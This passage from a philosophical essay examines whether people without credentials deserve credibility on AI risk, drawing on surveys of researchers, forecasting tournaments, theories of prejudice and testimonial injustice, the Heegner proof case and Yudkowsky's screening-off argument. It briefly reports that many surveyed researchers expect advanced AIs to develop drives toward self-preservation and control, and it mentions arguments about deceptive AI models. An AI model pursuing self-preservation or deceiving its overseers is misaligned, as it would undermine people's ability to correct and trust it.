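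A sceptic could also argue from Field's reasoning that if unfamiliarity explains why some people are not worried, it may explain other people's worry too. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with some machine learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, and the most concerned respondents in general were slightly less familiar with machine learning. Neither inference is safe without evidence about whether the unfamiliarity or the level of concern came first.

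Knowing the terms is also a poor measure of understanding the ideas. Most respondents hardly knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what the thesis predicts. 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Both explanations are probably partly true, and a survey taken at one time cannot show how much each contributes. It would be more informative to teach the material to randomly chosen researchers for several weeks and see whether they changed their minds.

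The aide can conclude from the survey, without settling this, that an academic post in machine learning is not good evidence that someone has considered the main arguments about AI risk. Seventy per cent of the academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and the real figure would be higher if people interested in AI safety were more likely to respond. She should ask whether the professor has read the arguments. A researcher who dismisses the safety literature without reading it is treating it like astrology, and by Ballantyne's standard needs a good reason to do so.

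But knowing the safety vocabulary does not make people right, any more than a diploma in phrenology would. The aide would like to see that people who know a subject make better predictions about it, and there is now some evidence about whether they do for AI.

### Whether experts forecast AI better than generalists

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, often on subjects in which they have no special training. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarises earlier research as showing that even subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own area. Like Ballantyne, it adds that skill in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others, in this case the skill of superforecasters.

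In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. They did not agree about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent.

Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own domain were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts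 both did far better than educated members of the public, but neither group's individual forecasters beat the simple rule of assuming that current trends would continue.

The experts did better on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results of three language model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

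| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This is weaker evidence that knowing about AI helps than it appears, because the four outcomes are not independent tests. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and anyone who underestimated that would probably have done badly on all four. The experts did not do well in absolute terms either, since on average they gave the outcomes only a one in four chance.

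On the climate questions, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. They may have understood AI better, or they may just have been more optimistic about technology in general. There are too few questions to tell which.

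The aide cannot use the scores on these questions to choose between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent, because the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

Since 2022 the superforecasters have come to expect as much progress as the experts do. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. For the end of 2026, the two groups expected models to manage tasks of 3.4 and 3.5 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, which suggests that both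 groups were still expecting too little. The panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, so they are not directly comparable to the AI experts of 2022, but a hearer should no longer assume that the specialists expect faster progress.

People with modest credentials can also forecast some aspects of AI well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Of those with any experience in AI, 80 per cent had five years or less. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. The median was also nearly exact for a test of machine learning research tasks. This does not show that a junior researcher is as good a guide as a professor, because the survey had no comparison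 group of senior researchers and a median of 421 forecasts is usually more accurate than a single one.

The same forecasters did much worse on questions about AI outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did. Someone who had learned to trust them about mathematics scores would have had little reason to trust them about revenue or public opinion, although all the questions were about AI.

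## What makes reliance on credentials a prejudice

An aide who asks a machine learning professor to predict an election is mistaken about what the professor knows. People often make such mistakes without being prejudiced. They overrate a title because nobody has told them how little it covers, and they stop when somebody does. Most philosophers think prejudice requires more than a mistake, but they disagree about what else is required.

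### Fricker's definition and Allport's test

Fricker gives the standard account. She defines a prejudicial stereotype as a widely held, disparaging association between a social group and some attribute. The association generalises about the group, and the person who holds it resists counter-evidence to some extent, usually in a way that deserves blame, because of "an ethically bad affective investment", such as contempt for the group.

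The belief that people without degrees cannot do serious research easily meets the conditions about the group, but so does the belief that people without medical training cannot remove an appendix, and nobody should give up that second belief. Only resistance to counterevidence and the motive for it separate a prejudice from an ordinary unflattering generalisation. With credentials, the motive might be contempt for people with little schooling. It might also be vanity, since someone who gave up six years and a good salary for a doctorate may badly want to believe that it proves their ability.

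Fricker also defines prejudice more broadly, as a favourable or unfavourable judgement that someone protects from counter-evidence because of an emotional stake in it. This makes it matter less whether people without degrees are a social group in her sense, which is debatable. Vinten (2025), in *On Prejudice*, points out that one of Fricker's examples is about journal referees who are prejudiced against a research method. In this broader sense, the aide could be prejudiced in favour of professors, or against them if she is too emotionally attached to the theory that technology companies have bought the computer science departments.

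The psychologist Gordon Allport had already proposed a simpler test in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). Everybody forms judgements before seeing all the evidence, and Allport thought these "become prejudices only if they are not reversible when exposed to new knowledge". Fricker illustrates the difference with Solomon, a character she takes from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in an isolated farming village and believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thinking. Everyone he trusts says so, and he has never met a woman who pursued it. Fricker thinks he has made an honest mistake, but that his belief is a prejudice if he still holds it after going to university and studying alongside women who are plainly good at abstract thinking.

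So a belief can become a prejudice without changing, and it need not be false. Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, notes that someone can hold a true stereotype as a prejudice, because he would have kept it if the evidence had been different. In the earlier example of an established field, speakers without doctorates are in fact less often competent. One hearer who believes this might drop the belief if a good survey contradicted it, while another would look for something wrong with the survey. Only the second hearer is prejudiced, and asking them both what they think of doctorates would not reveal this.

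### Begby's objection

In *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, Begby argues that Solomon may be perfectly rational to keep his belief. People's prejudices are seldom as crude as the belief that every woman is worse at abstract thinking than every man, which one clever woman would refute. Begby compares them to generic judgements such as "ducks lay eggs", which people rightly accept although male ducks lay none. Solomon more plausibly believes that women are less intelligent on average, and that some are brilliant. He would expect to meet the brilliant ones at a university, since universities select for intelligence. In the terms used earlier, meeting them has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because he would meet clever women there whether or not he was right about women in general.

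The argument applies equally to credentials. If organisers invite only the self-taught speakers who have impressed them, a listener who believes that few self-taught people understand machine learning could meet ten impressive ones and reasonably still believe it.

Begby defines a prejudice as a negative, false stereotype about a social group, regardless of how its holder responds to evidence. His critics complain that this is not what prejudice means. Madva (2022), in *Shadowboxing with Social Justice Warriors*, a review of Begby's later book, calls his use of the word idiosyncratic. Madva also doubts that Fricker or anyone else holds the view Begby attacks, since everyone accepts that a few exceptions don't refute a generic belief. Vinten repeats an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in which one person believes that men are more violent than women because she has seen solid evidence,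 and another rejects that evidence because he does not want the claim to be true. Begby's book no longer requires a prejudice to be false, so its definition counts her as prejudiced but not him, which is the wrong way round.

Vinten takes his other, more interesting reply from Giulia Napolitano. Some generic judgements, such as "American barns are red", are about how common something is. Others are about what a kind of thing is like by nature. "Sea turtles are long-lived" is true even though many die young, since the ones that live long do so because they are sea turtles. Napolitano thinks prejudices are of the second kind. If Solomon believes women are by nature worse at abstract thinking, he has to consider much more than the women in his seminar. He will also learn at university that academic institutions shut women out for centuries, which explains what he saw in his village without any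 difference in nature. Napolitano admits this does not prove Begby wrong. Vinten, who defends the standard account, concedes that its supporters need to say more about which new knowledge should overturn a prejudgement.

This reply needs adjusting for credentials, because the belief that training makes people competent is also about causes, yet it is not a prejudice. Still, the distinction suggests asking why the hearer thinks a missing degree matters. If she thinks the self-taught man lacks training, she should raise her opinion of him when she learns that he has worked through the same textbooks as the professor's students. If she thinks that able people generally get degrees, she should raise it when she learns that he left school to support his family. If neither fact changes her opinion, she probably thinks something is wrong with the sort of person who has no degree.

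Begby seems right that a few exceptions need not overturn a belief about a group. But the aide has to judge one man, and Begby's argument does not justify ignoring evidence about him. Begby himself says that Solomon must give the women he meets due recognition for their intelligence, even if he doesn't change his belief about other women. Suppose the self-taught man shows the aide work that a competent person is 30 times more likely to produce than an incompetent one. On the earlier figures for an established field, the chance that he is competent rises from 4.7 per cent to about 60 per cent. The aide can keep her low opinion of speakers without doctorates in general, but she cannot reasonably keep her estimate of this man's chance of being competent at 5 per cent.

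### Signs of prejudice and their innocent explanations

Nobody can observe an affective investment directly, and people may not know they have one. Resistance to counter-evidence does show in people's behavior, but an unprejudiced hearer might do nearly everything a prejudiced one does, for a better reason.

The most obvious sign of prejudice is that a hearer sees good work and doesn't change her opinion of the person who did it. The aide has a good excuse, since she can't judge the experiments herself. A researcher she trusts could test whether that is the real reason by telling her that the man's experiments are sound. If she still rates him exactly as before, her ignorance of machine learning no longer explains the rating. It would also be suspicious if the professor's papers, which she can't follow either, had impressed her.

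Some hearers admit that the work is good but deny its author the credit, saying that he was lucky or got it from somebody else. They are sometimes right, as in Grundmann's example of Max, who has many true mathematical beliefs but got them all from Andrew. The less likely someone is to be competent, the more reasonable it is to suspect luck. But a hearer can check these explanations. A lucky forecaster will probably do worse next time, and a man who copied an experiment will have trouble explaining why it needed a particular control. A prejudiced hearer doesn't check, or she changes her explanation from luck to copying when the author succeeds again.

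In *Prejudice in Testimonial Justification*, Boncompagni (2021) thinks that prejudiced people are so hard to persuade because a prejudice works as a rule about what can count as evidence. She compares them to a king, adapted from Wittgenstein, who has grown up believing that the world began when he was born. Carbon dating would not convince him, because he would say that the old-looking carbon came into existence with everything else. A hearer is in much the same position if she can't describe any achievement that would convince her that a person without a degree was competent.

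Other hearers never face this problem because they refuse to look. Maitra describes David, who thinks that black people are lazy because most of the black residents of his apartment building are unemployed. Many black people in his neighbourhood are counterexamples, and he would change his mind if he got to know them, but he avoids them because he dislikes black people. David does not count as prejudiced under Allport's test, since new knowledge would reverse his judgement. Maitra thinks he is prejudiced anyway, and that Fricker's definition should cover people who fail to gather easily available evidence for reasons like his. This seems right, because otherwise people could avoid being prejudiced by avoiding evidence against their views.

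Most people who don't look at something are merely busy. Begby points out that everyone leaves nearly all the available evidence unexamined. Few people who distrust used-car salesmen have ever checked whether the salesmen are dishonest. One way to tell a busy person from a prejudiced one is to ask what she thinks of the work she hasn't read. If she only lacked time, she should say she doesn't know whether it is good. It suggests prejudice if she is sure the work is worthless, or if she turns down a one-page summary of it from a colleague she trusts but finds an hour for an equally unpromising paper by a professor. She may also say that she has never seen good work by an amateur, but that is very weak evidence if she throws all amateur work away unread.

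A hearer may also demand more proof from people without credentials than from everybody else. This is often justified, though it looks like the most unfair habit of all. Suppose the aide wants to be 90 per cent sure that a speaker is competent. In the established field, a speaker with a doctorate starts at 40 per cent and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13.5. A speaker without one starts at 4.7 per cent and needs a ratio of about 182. The aide can fairly ask the speaker without a doctorate for evidence more than 13 times as strong. In the young field, where fewer of the competent people have doctorates, she can fairly ask for evidence only about 4 times as strong. A hearer who brings her habits from medicine to AI risk will therefore probably ask for too much.

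This arithmetic justifies a higher standard, but not one that keeps rising. The aide might say she will believe the man once another laboratory repeats his result. If that laboratory succeeds and she then asks for a second one, his lack of a doctorate can't be the reason, because she knew about it when she set the standard. She might have another reason, such as learning that the first laboratory belongs to his brother. It would help if she wrote down what would satisfy her before she looked at the evidence.

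### Kurt Heegner's proof

The case of the German mathematician Kurt Heegner shows how hard these tests are to apply to real people. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this often stops being true when mathematicians extend the whole numbers using the square root of a negative number. With the square root of −5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class number one problem, which goes back to conjectures that Gauss published in 1801, is to list all such systems in which factorisation stays unique. By 1934 mathematicians knew of nine and had proved that there was at most one more. In 1952 Heegner, who was 58, published a proof that there was no tenth. The proof was essentially correct, but mathematicians did not accept it until after he died in 1965.

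Heegner was less of an amateur than this suggests. Schappacher (2008) reports in *Haben Laien heute in der Mathematik eine Chance* that Heegner had a doctorate from Jena for work on radio transmitters and earned a higher doctorate in Berlin in 1938 with his mathematical papers. But Patterson notes in *The life of Kurt Heegner* that he never held a university appointment. So he had credentials but hardly any institutional standing. Few people knew anything about him, and fanciful stories circulated instead.

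Two journals that summarise new mathematics reviewed Heegner's 1952 paper, whose title in English is *Diophantine analysis and modular forms*. In one, Bruno Schoeneberg wrote in 1954 that he could not understand the proof in several places. Patterson, who wrote a new review of the paper in 2011, thinks that neither original reviewer made much effort to follow the argument. The doubts soon led mathematicians to believe that Heegner was wrong, and those at a conference in Boulder reaffirmed this belief in 1963. People commonly said that he had relied on an unproved conjecture by Heinrich Weber. In *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, Stark (2007) calls this "absolutely false" of the proof, although Heegner did use the conjecture in unrelated parts of the paper. The mistake was therefore easy to make, but a careful reader could have corrected it.

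Readers had several reasons for doubt that had nothing to do with who Heegner was. He wrote tersely and used outdated terms. Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, calls the style "amateurish and rather mystical". At one important step, Heegner asserted without proof that two complicated functions take whole-number values where he needed them to. He also relied on a difficult theory, complex multiplication, which nobody had used so fully to solve an open problem. Patterson says that mathematicians were right to doubt the published results in that theory, because the literature contained errors. Birch thinks that by 1952 nobody was left who knew Weber's textbook on the subject well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done.

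Checking Heegner's proof also took a lot of work. When Birch first saw it in 1966, he had heard that it was wrong. He had to read Weber first, in a language he did not know well, and he decided only by the end of 1967 that Heegner was right. A mathematician who declined to spend that long on a stranger's obscure paper was behaving differently from David, because David could have talked to his neighbours.

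This excuse is weaker for the few experts who read German easily and knew the theory. Patterson holds Max Deuring, Carl Ludwig Siegel and the school of Helmut Hasse responsible. All of them commented on Heegner's work after 1966, once Harold Stark and Alan Baker had solved the problem by other methods, and Deuring declared Heegner's argument correct in 1968. They could presumably have examined it ten years earlier. Patterson suggests that leading German mathematicians were perhaps less willing to put effort into the work of "an eccentric outsider" than into that of an established figure.

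Heegner's other results in the paper give some support to this suggestion. He showed that certain whole numbers are the areas of right-angled triangles whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. Birch says this part was clearly correct, and Patterson says mathematicians ignored it almost completely. The supposed gap in the other proof can't explain that neglect, but unfashionable subject matter might. The paper depended on the theory of modular functions, which Birch recalls most mathematicians had hardly heard of.

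Schappacher compares Heegner with Andrew Wiles, who announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Cambridge in 1993. The proof had a serious gap, but the leading number theorists in the audience believed it, and Schappacher thinks this was partly because Wiles was already a very successful mathematician. He adds that the argument looked convincing and used the newest theories, so it is impossible to say how much Wiles's reputation contributed. It was also reasonable to expect more from somebody with his record. A more telling difference is that experts studied Wiles's argument closely and were criticising it within weeks, while Heegner waited more than a decade for readers who would work through his.

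Mathematicians had not always shut Heegner out. When he submitted an earlier paper in 1929, Hasse demanded repeated revisions. Another mathematician, Erich Bessel-Hagen, visited Heegner in Berlin over Christmas 1930 to help with the manuscript, and Hasse's journal published it in 1932. A respected journal also published the 1952 proof.

The apparent gaps, the writing and the unreliable literature are enough to explain why a reader in 1952 would not have believed Heegner. They do not fully explain why nobody settled the matter for about fifteen years, when the problem was famous and several people could have checked his solution. His low standing probably caused some of the delay by making the paper seem less worth checking, but nobody can say how much.

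That still doesn't show that anyone was prejudiced. The experts changed their minds fairly quickly once Stark's proof had given them a reason to read Heegner's, so they were not prejudiced by Allport's test. Maitra's wider definition would count them as prejudiced if they had ignored easily available evidence out of contempt. But the evidence was hard to get at, and neither Patterson nor Birch quotes anyone who refused to read the paper because its author had no post.

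## Whether people without credentials can suffer testimonial injustice

If prejudice delayed the acceptance of Heegner's proof, mathematicians went without a result they could have had in 1952, and Heegner himself may have been wronged. Fricker argues that a hearer commits testimonial injustice when prejudice leads her to give a speaker less credibility than her evidence supports, and that this wrongs him as a knower even if it does him no other harm. Some hearers are prejudiced against people who have no degree or post, so on Fricker's account those hearers can commit testimonial injustice against such people.

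In the earlier example of an established field, however, very few speakers without doctorates are competent. If the aide knows that and nothing else about the self-taught man, her low opinion of him matches her evidence. By Fricker's standard she does him no injustice, even if he is right about everything.

Fricker counts only credibility deficits as testimonial injustice, because overrating somebody rarely insults him. She also denies that distributing credibility fairly poses a puzzle, since credibility is not scarce. Lackey disagrees and argues that a hearer can match credibility to the evidence and still commit what she calls distributive testimonial injustice. The distribution does seem to matter when two speakers contradict each other. If an aide hears a professor and a self-taught man disagree, she cannot believe both, so being too impressed by the professor will lead her to disbelieve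 the self-taught man even if she has nothing against him.

### Fricker's own cases

Fricker's main example is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson is a black man in Alabama in 1935, accused of raping a young white woman. His lawyer proves that her attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but racial prejudice keeps the white jurors from believing him. The same prejudice affects his work, his legal rights and nearly everything else he does. Fricker calls an injustice systematic when it comes from a prejudice that affects a person in many parts of life.

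Fricker calls a testimonial injustice incidental when the prejudice matters only in a particular setting, and both of her examples come from academic life. In one, journal referees are prejudiced against a research method and give too little credibility to authors who use it. In the other, most of the scientists at a large conference think philosophers of science are out of touch with real research, and they dismiss what the few philosophers there say. Neither group is likely to face the same prejudice from a bank or a court. But Fricker thinks an incidental injustice that keeps happening can ruin somebody's life if it blocks the project that made that life worth living.

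The conference example comes close to supporting the argument. The philosophers presumably had doctorates but little standing with that audience, and the scientists judged them by their profession before considering what they said. It is hard to see why this would be an injustice to philosophers of science but not to self-taught people.

Hearers can also turn against a subject because of the people they associate with it. In *A Tale of Two Injustices*, Davis (2021) describes a doctor who starts telling his colleagues what he has learned about fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain. Another doctor cuts him off, saying that the patients are women looking for attention. Davis is concerned with groups such as women and disabled people, but a professor who brought up human extinction could have a similar experience if her colleagues associated the subject with amateurs on web forums.

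Fricker contrasts these cases with innocent error. In her example, an ethicist looks up a man online, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. He is actually an ethicist who works in a medical department. When he criticises a theory in her specialism, she gives his opinion less weight than she would give another ethicist's. She has underrated him, but Fricker thinks this is not a testimonial injustice, and would not be one even if the mistake came from a careless search. A mathematician who did not know about Heegner's doctorate and took him for an untrained amateur would have made the same kind of mistake.

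Maitra doubts that unprejudiced hearers are always innocent. She imagines Arthur, a black man in a segregated society where black people get hardly any schooling. He has taught himself accounting and applies for a job. Simon, the employer, relies on a generalisation that is accurate in their society. He does not believe that Arthur can do the work and never gives him a trial. Arthur does not get the job and is likely to miss out on others in the same way, so the harm is much like Tom Robinson's. Maitra takes this similarity as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to call Arthur's case testimonial injustice too.

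It may be clearer to keep the term "testimonial injustice" for cases of prejudice and say that Simon wrongs Arthur in another way. Simon seems to wrong him because he could have given Arthur some accounts and watched what he did with them.

### Whether prejudice about education follows people through life

Graduates are open about disliking people with less education. Kuppens, Spears and colleagues (2018), in *Educationism and the irony of meritocracy*, asked 448 Americans how warmly they felt towards various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. People with four-year degrees rated highly educated people 71.6 on average and people who had not studied beyond high school 43.8. Respondents who had not studied beyond high school rated the same two groups 69.2 and 62.8, so even they did not prefer their own group. In another study, 70 students, most of them Dutch or German, thought less educated people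 were more to blame for their situation than the poor were, and less deserving of government help.

Dislike of this kind could be the bad motive that Fricker's definition of prejudice requires. But Kuppens and colleagues measured whether participants liked, blamed and saw less educated people as competent, not whether they believed what those people said, and a graduate can dislike someone and still believe him. Participants did rate less educated people as much less competent, but that rating may be partly accurate.

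The dislike also seems to shrink when people know more about an individual. In another experiment, 432 people read short descriptions of four imaginary men, with details such as where they lived and whether they had a dog. Graduates liked the better educated men more by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with about one and a quarter standard deviations among people with four-year degrees in the American survey. The samples and questions differed, so this comparison is rough.

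Education is also closely related to income, unemployment and health. That is not evidence of prejudice by itself, since employers may pay graduates more for their skills. Combined with the dislike, though, it makes it likely that employers, officials and doctors all have an unfairly low opinion of some people with little schooling. Fricker notes that an accent can suggest a speaker's education and class, and can affect how much strangers believe what the speaker says. For somebody who left school early and sounds like it, the injustice is probably systematic. The engineer who left school at sixteen and now works at a famous laboratory has standing nearly everywhere because of his employer's name, so if academics dismiss his papers out of prejudice, the injustice is incidental.

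People with doctorates can have too little standing as well. De Cruz (2018), in *Prestige Bias*, examined 1,254 permanent or tenure-track jobs that philosophers got between 2012 and 2017. The 20 highest-ranked departments filled 97 of these jobs, 88 of them with people who had doctorates from the same 20 departments. They hired only one graduate of an unranked department, although such graduates got 31 per cent of all 1,254 jobs.

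De Cruz admits that these figures could arise without bias, if the best departments train the best philosophers. Brian Leiter had already suggested on his blog, Leiter Reports (2016), that an earlier talk of hers about "prestige" might as well have been about "excellence". Her best evidence against this explanation comes from other fields. Among sociologists, the prestige of a person's doctoral department had a large effect on where they got a job but only a small effect on their later productivity. In management, graduates of top departments got more prestigious first jobs than others with equally strong publication records.

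This is fair evidence that hiring committees in those fields overrate prestige, but they could do that without being prejudiced. City College in New York once cut 637 applicants for a philosophy job to 27, partly by looking for doctorates from good universities, but its staff may just have been short of time. De Cruz thinks sifting applications this way is an injustice regardless. She calls it testimonial quieting, a term from the philosopher Kristie Dotson. The sifting would meet Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice only if prejudice explained why the committee trusted some universities and not others.

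### Whether it matters that people earn credentials

People earn credentials, unlike their race or sex, so it may seem that a speaker who dislikes how people treat him for lacking a doctorate should get one. Many people do think education depends on effort. In a representative survey of 1,575 people in Flanders, Kuppens and colleagues found that respondents thought getting a degree depended more on hard work, and less on luck, than succeeding in a job did.

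People who take a lack of credentials as a sign of lower competence are probably too confident in that judgment. Darnon et al. (2024) note that poorer children do worse at school than richer ones even when researchers control for ability. According to De Cruz, the children of alumni are about twice as likely as other applicants to get into prestigious American universities, and only 14 per cent of the students at such universities come from the lowest socio-economic background. Some able people also don't know which universities matter. The philosopher Tommie Shelby says he went to Florida A&M by chance, because hardly anyone in his family had been to university.

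Even if everyone had the same chance of getting a degree, the objection would fail. Philosophers of science choose their profession, but it is still unjust to dismiss them out of prejudice. The work required for a doctorate does not justify giving it more weight than the evidence supports. The self-taught man could be right about deceptive AI models at forty even if he was lazy at eighteen.

### What readers owe to strangers

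Maitra's example of Zara raises a more serious problem. Zara reads the news online and finds many more articles than she has time to read. She knows little about the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, but has seen some of its offensive placards. When a writer introduces himself as a "committed tea-partier", she deletes his article because she doubts she could trust it, though he is reliable on the subject.

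Maitra thinks Zara is prejudiced, because deleting everything such people write keeps her from finding evidence against her view. But Maitra doesn't think Zara wrongs the writer, because Zara never owed him a fair assessment. At worst, Zara harms herself by missing something she would have liked to know. The same would presumably be true if she deleted articles by people without degrees.

*Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice* sympathises with this conclusion but treats the example as open to dispute. Some philosophers hold that people need to respond properly only to the evidence they have, not to evidence they could easily get. On that view, Zara is merely ignorant. Perrine, the paper's author, prefers an example that stipulates that the hearer is prejudiced. She finds a speaker slightly less credible as a result, but still believes him. It is hard to say how she has harmed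 him as a giver of knowledge, since she now has the knowledge he was trying to give her.

One could reply that Zara does the writer a very small injustice. Maitra answers that this would make testimonial injustice far too common, and that we would still have to explain why Tom Robinson's case is so much worse. Her own explanation is that jurors, by agreeing to serve, take on an obligation to give each witness the credibility the evidence demands. They would wrong Robinson even if they stopped listening out of laziness, while Zara may ignore any article she likes. Maitra mentions another possible explanation, that Robinson has much more at stake than the writer.

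Maitra seems right about Zara, so the original argument needs a restriction. A prejudiced hearer commits testimonial injustice against people without credentials only if she owes them a fair assessment, and most readers do not owe one to most writers.

### Whether anyone can identify a single case

Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez (2022), in *Testimonial Injustice: The Facts of the Matter*, argue that nobody can establish that a particular hearer has committed testimonial injustice, unless perhaps she admits to being prejudiced. An observer would have to know that she was prejudiced, that she gave the speaker too little credibility, and that she did so because of the prejudice.

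Psychologists have tried to detect hidden prejudice with tests such as the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with pleasant or unpleasant words. But a person's score can change a lot within weeks, and it predicts behaviour poorly. A review of 492 studies, with more than 87,000 participants, found no evidence that changing people's scores on such tests changed their behaviour. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez also deny that a hearer owes a speaker an exact amount of credibility. Two unprejudiced people with the same evidence may differ in how much they believe a speaker because one is more cautious.

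They are probably right that the cause is usually impossible to establish, as it is even in Heegner's well-documented case. Their argument about credibility is less convincing. If the aide still thinks the self-taught man 5 per cent likely to be competent after learning that his work is excellent, her estimate is too low by any sensible standard, even though nobody can say whether it should be 55 or 65 per cent.

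Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez accept that testimonial injustice is common and shows up in patterns. Someone who consistently scores women's CVs lower than equivalent CVs from men is biased, even though nobody can prove that bias decided any one score. They think such patterns justify preventive measures. Patterns involving credentials are harder to interpret, because a missing degree may well be a reason to score an otherwise identical CV lower, while a woman's name is not. To find prejudice about degrees, researchers would have to show that people still mark down those without degrees after learning how good their work is.

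### Duties that come with a role

Asking what hearers should do therefore makes more sense than accusing them one at a time. Maitra discusses jurors and police officers, but her reasoning seems to apply to anyone who has agreed to assess what other people say. A juror can take an expert witness's qualifications into account, but she owes every witness her attention and has to let the evidence change her mind.

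A listener can wrong a speaker even without being prejudiced. Maitra imagines a police officer who dismisses a rape victim's report because she seems shifty. Even if seeming shifty were a reliable sign of lying, the officer would wrong her by not checking further. A man who disbelieved his neighbour's excuse for missing lunch for the same reason would not wrong the neighbour.

A referee can decline to review a paper, but once she accepts, she owes the author a proper reading, whether or not he has a university address. If she cannot follow the argument, she should tell the editor so instead of guessing that it is wrong. By this standard, the two people who reviewed Heegner's paper in the 1950s owed him more effort than mathematicians who had only heard about it.

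Grant-makers have invited people to apply, and the applicants' careers may be at stake. Grant-makers cannot read hundreds of applications closely, but they can choose a first sift that is relevant to the work. De Cruz describes how the philosophy department at Sheffield handled about 150 job applications. The committee looked at anonymous CVs and asked only whether each candidate could teach the right subjects and had a suitable publication record. It then read the writing of the 20 who remained. The CVs still showed where candidates had studied, but the committee did not rank them by it. A grant-maker could similarly start with a one-page summary of each applicant's past work, and consider credentials later if it was unclear whether someone could carry out the project.

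A journalist's main duty is to her readers, and that may be a good reason to quote a professor rather than someone without a degree. She doesn't have to read carefully every theory she is emailed. But before she calls someone a crank in print, she should find out whether he is one, and his lack of a degree is not enough to show that.

The aide has a duty to the legislator to get the briefing right. If she has asked the self-taught man for his opinion, she also has a duty to him to consider it. Someone who reads essays about AI risk for pleasure has no such duty to the writers. He wrongs nobody by skipping those without doctorates, although in a young field he may miss most of the people worth reading.

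## When reading the argument makes the author's credentials irrelevant

A reader who finds a good argument in an essay by someone without a doctorate has to decide whether the missing doctorate is still a reason to doubt the conclusion. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, argues that it should make hardly any difference if the reader has the full argument and can follow it.

His reasoning uses a relation from probability theory called screening off. One fact screens off another from a claim if, once you know the first fact, learning the second does nothing to the probability of the claim. Yudkowsky's example is a pavement next to a sprinkler. When the sprinkler is running, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery, and the sprinkler runs for 10 per cent of the night. If all you know is that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 10 per cent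 of 90 per cent, or 9 per cent. If you know that the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90 per cent, and it stays at 90 per cent when you learn that it is also night:

P(slippery | sprinkler, night) = P(slippery | sprinkler).

The time of day affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so once you can see whether the sprinkler is on, knowing the time doesn't help you predict whether the pavement is wet.

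### From the truth to the expert's opinion

Yudkowsky thinks that a speaker's authority matters much less once the listener can assess the argument. He imagines Arthur, who hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and thinks it 90 per cent likely to be true. Arthur then hears an equally surprising claim from a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and thinks it 10 per cent likely. Both estimates are sensible. If both speakers then give equally good, full technical arguments, and Arthur understands them and checks the references, the geologist has at most a small advantage.

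The quality of an argument still matters after the reader learns the author's credentials. If someone hears one good argument and one full of unsupported steps, and then learns that both speakers are physicists, the claim with the good argument is still far more likely to be true.

Yudkowsky explains the difference by what causes what. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe it because they have seen those arguments. The geologist's opinion is therefore evidence that good arguments exist somewhere. Once Arthur has the arguments, he no longer needs evidence that they exist:

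P(claim | argument, credential) = P(claim | argument).

The geologist's reputation then adds nothing, much like the disciple's opinion in Goldman's formula for two experts.

The equation is about the claim, not the speaker's competence. The aide could accept the self-taught man's argument about deceptive models and still think he got lucky. If the man then made another claim without an argument, his lack of a doctorate would matter again.

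### When the credential still matters

Reading an argument makes its author's credentials irrelevant only if the credentials bear on the claim solely through the argument, the reader has the whole argument, and the reader evaluates it correctly. In practice, each of these conditions often fails.

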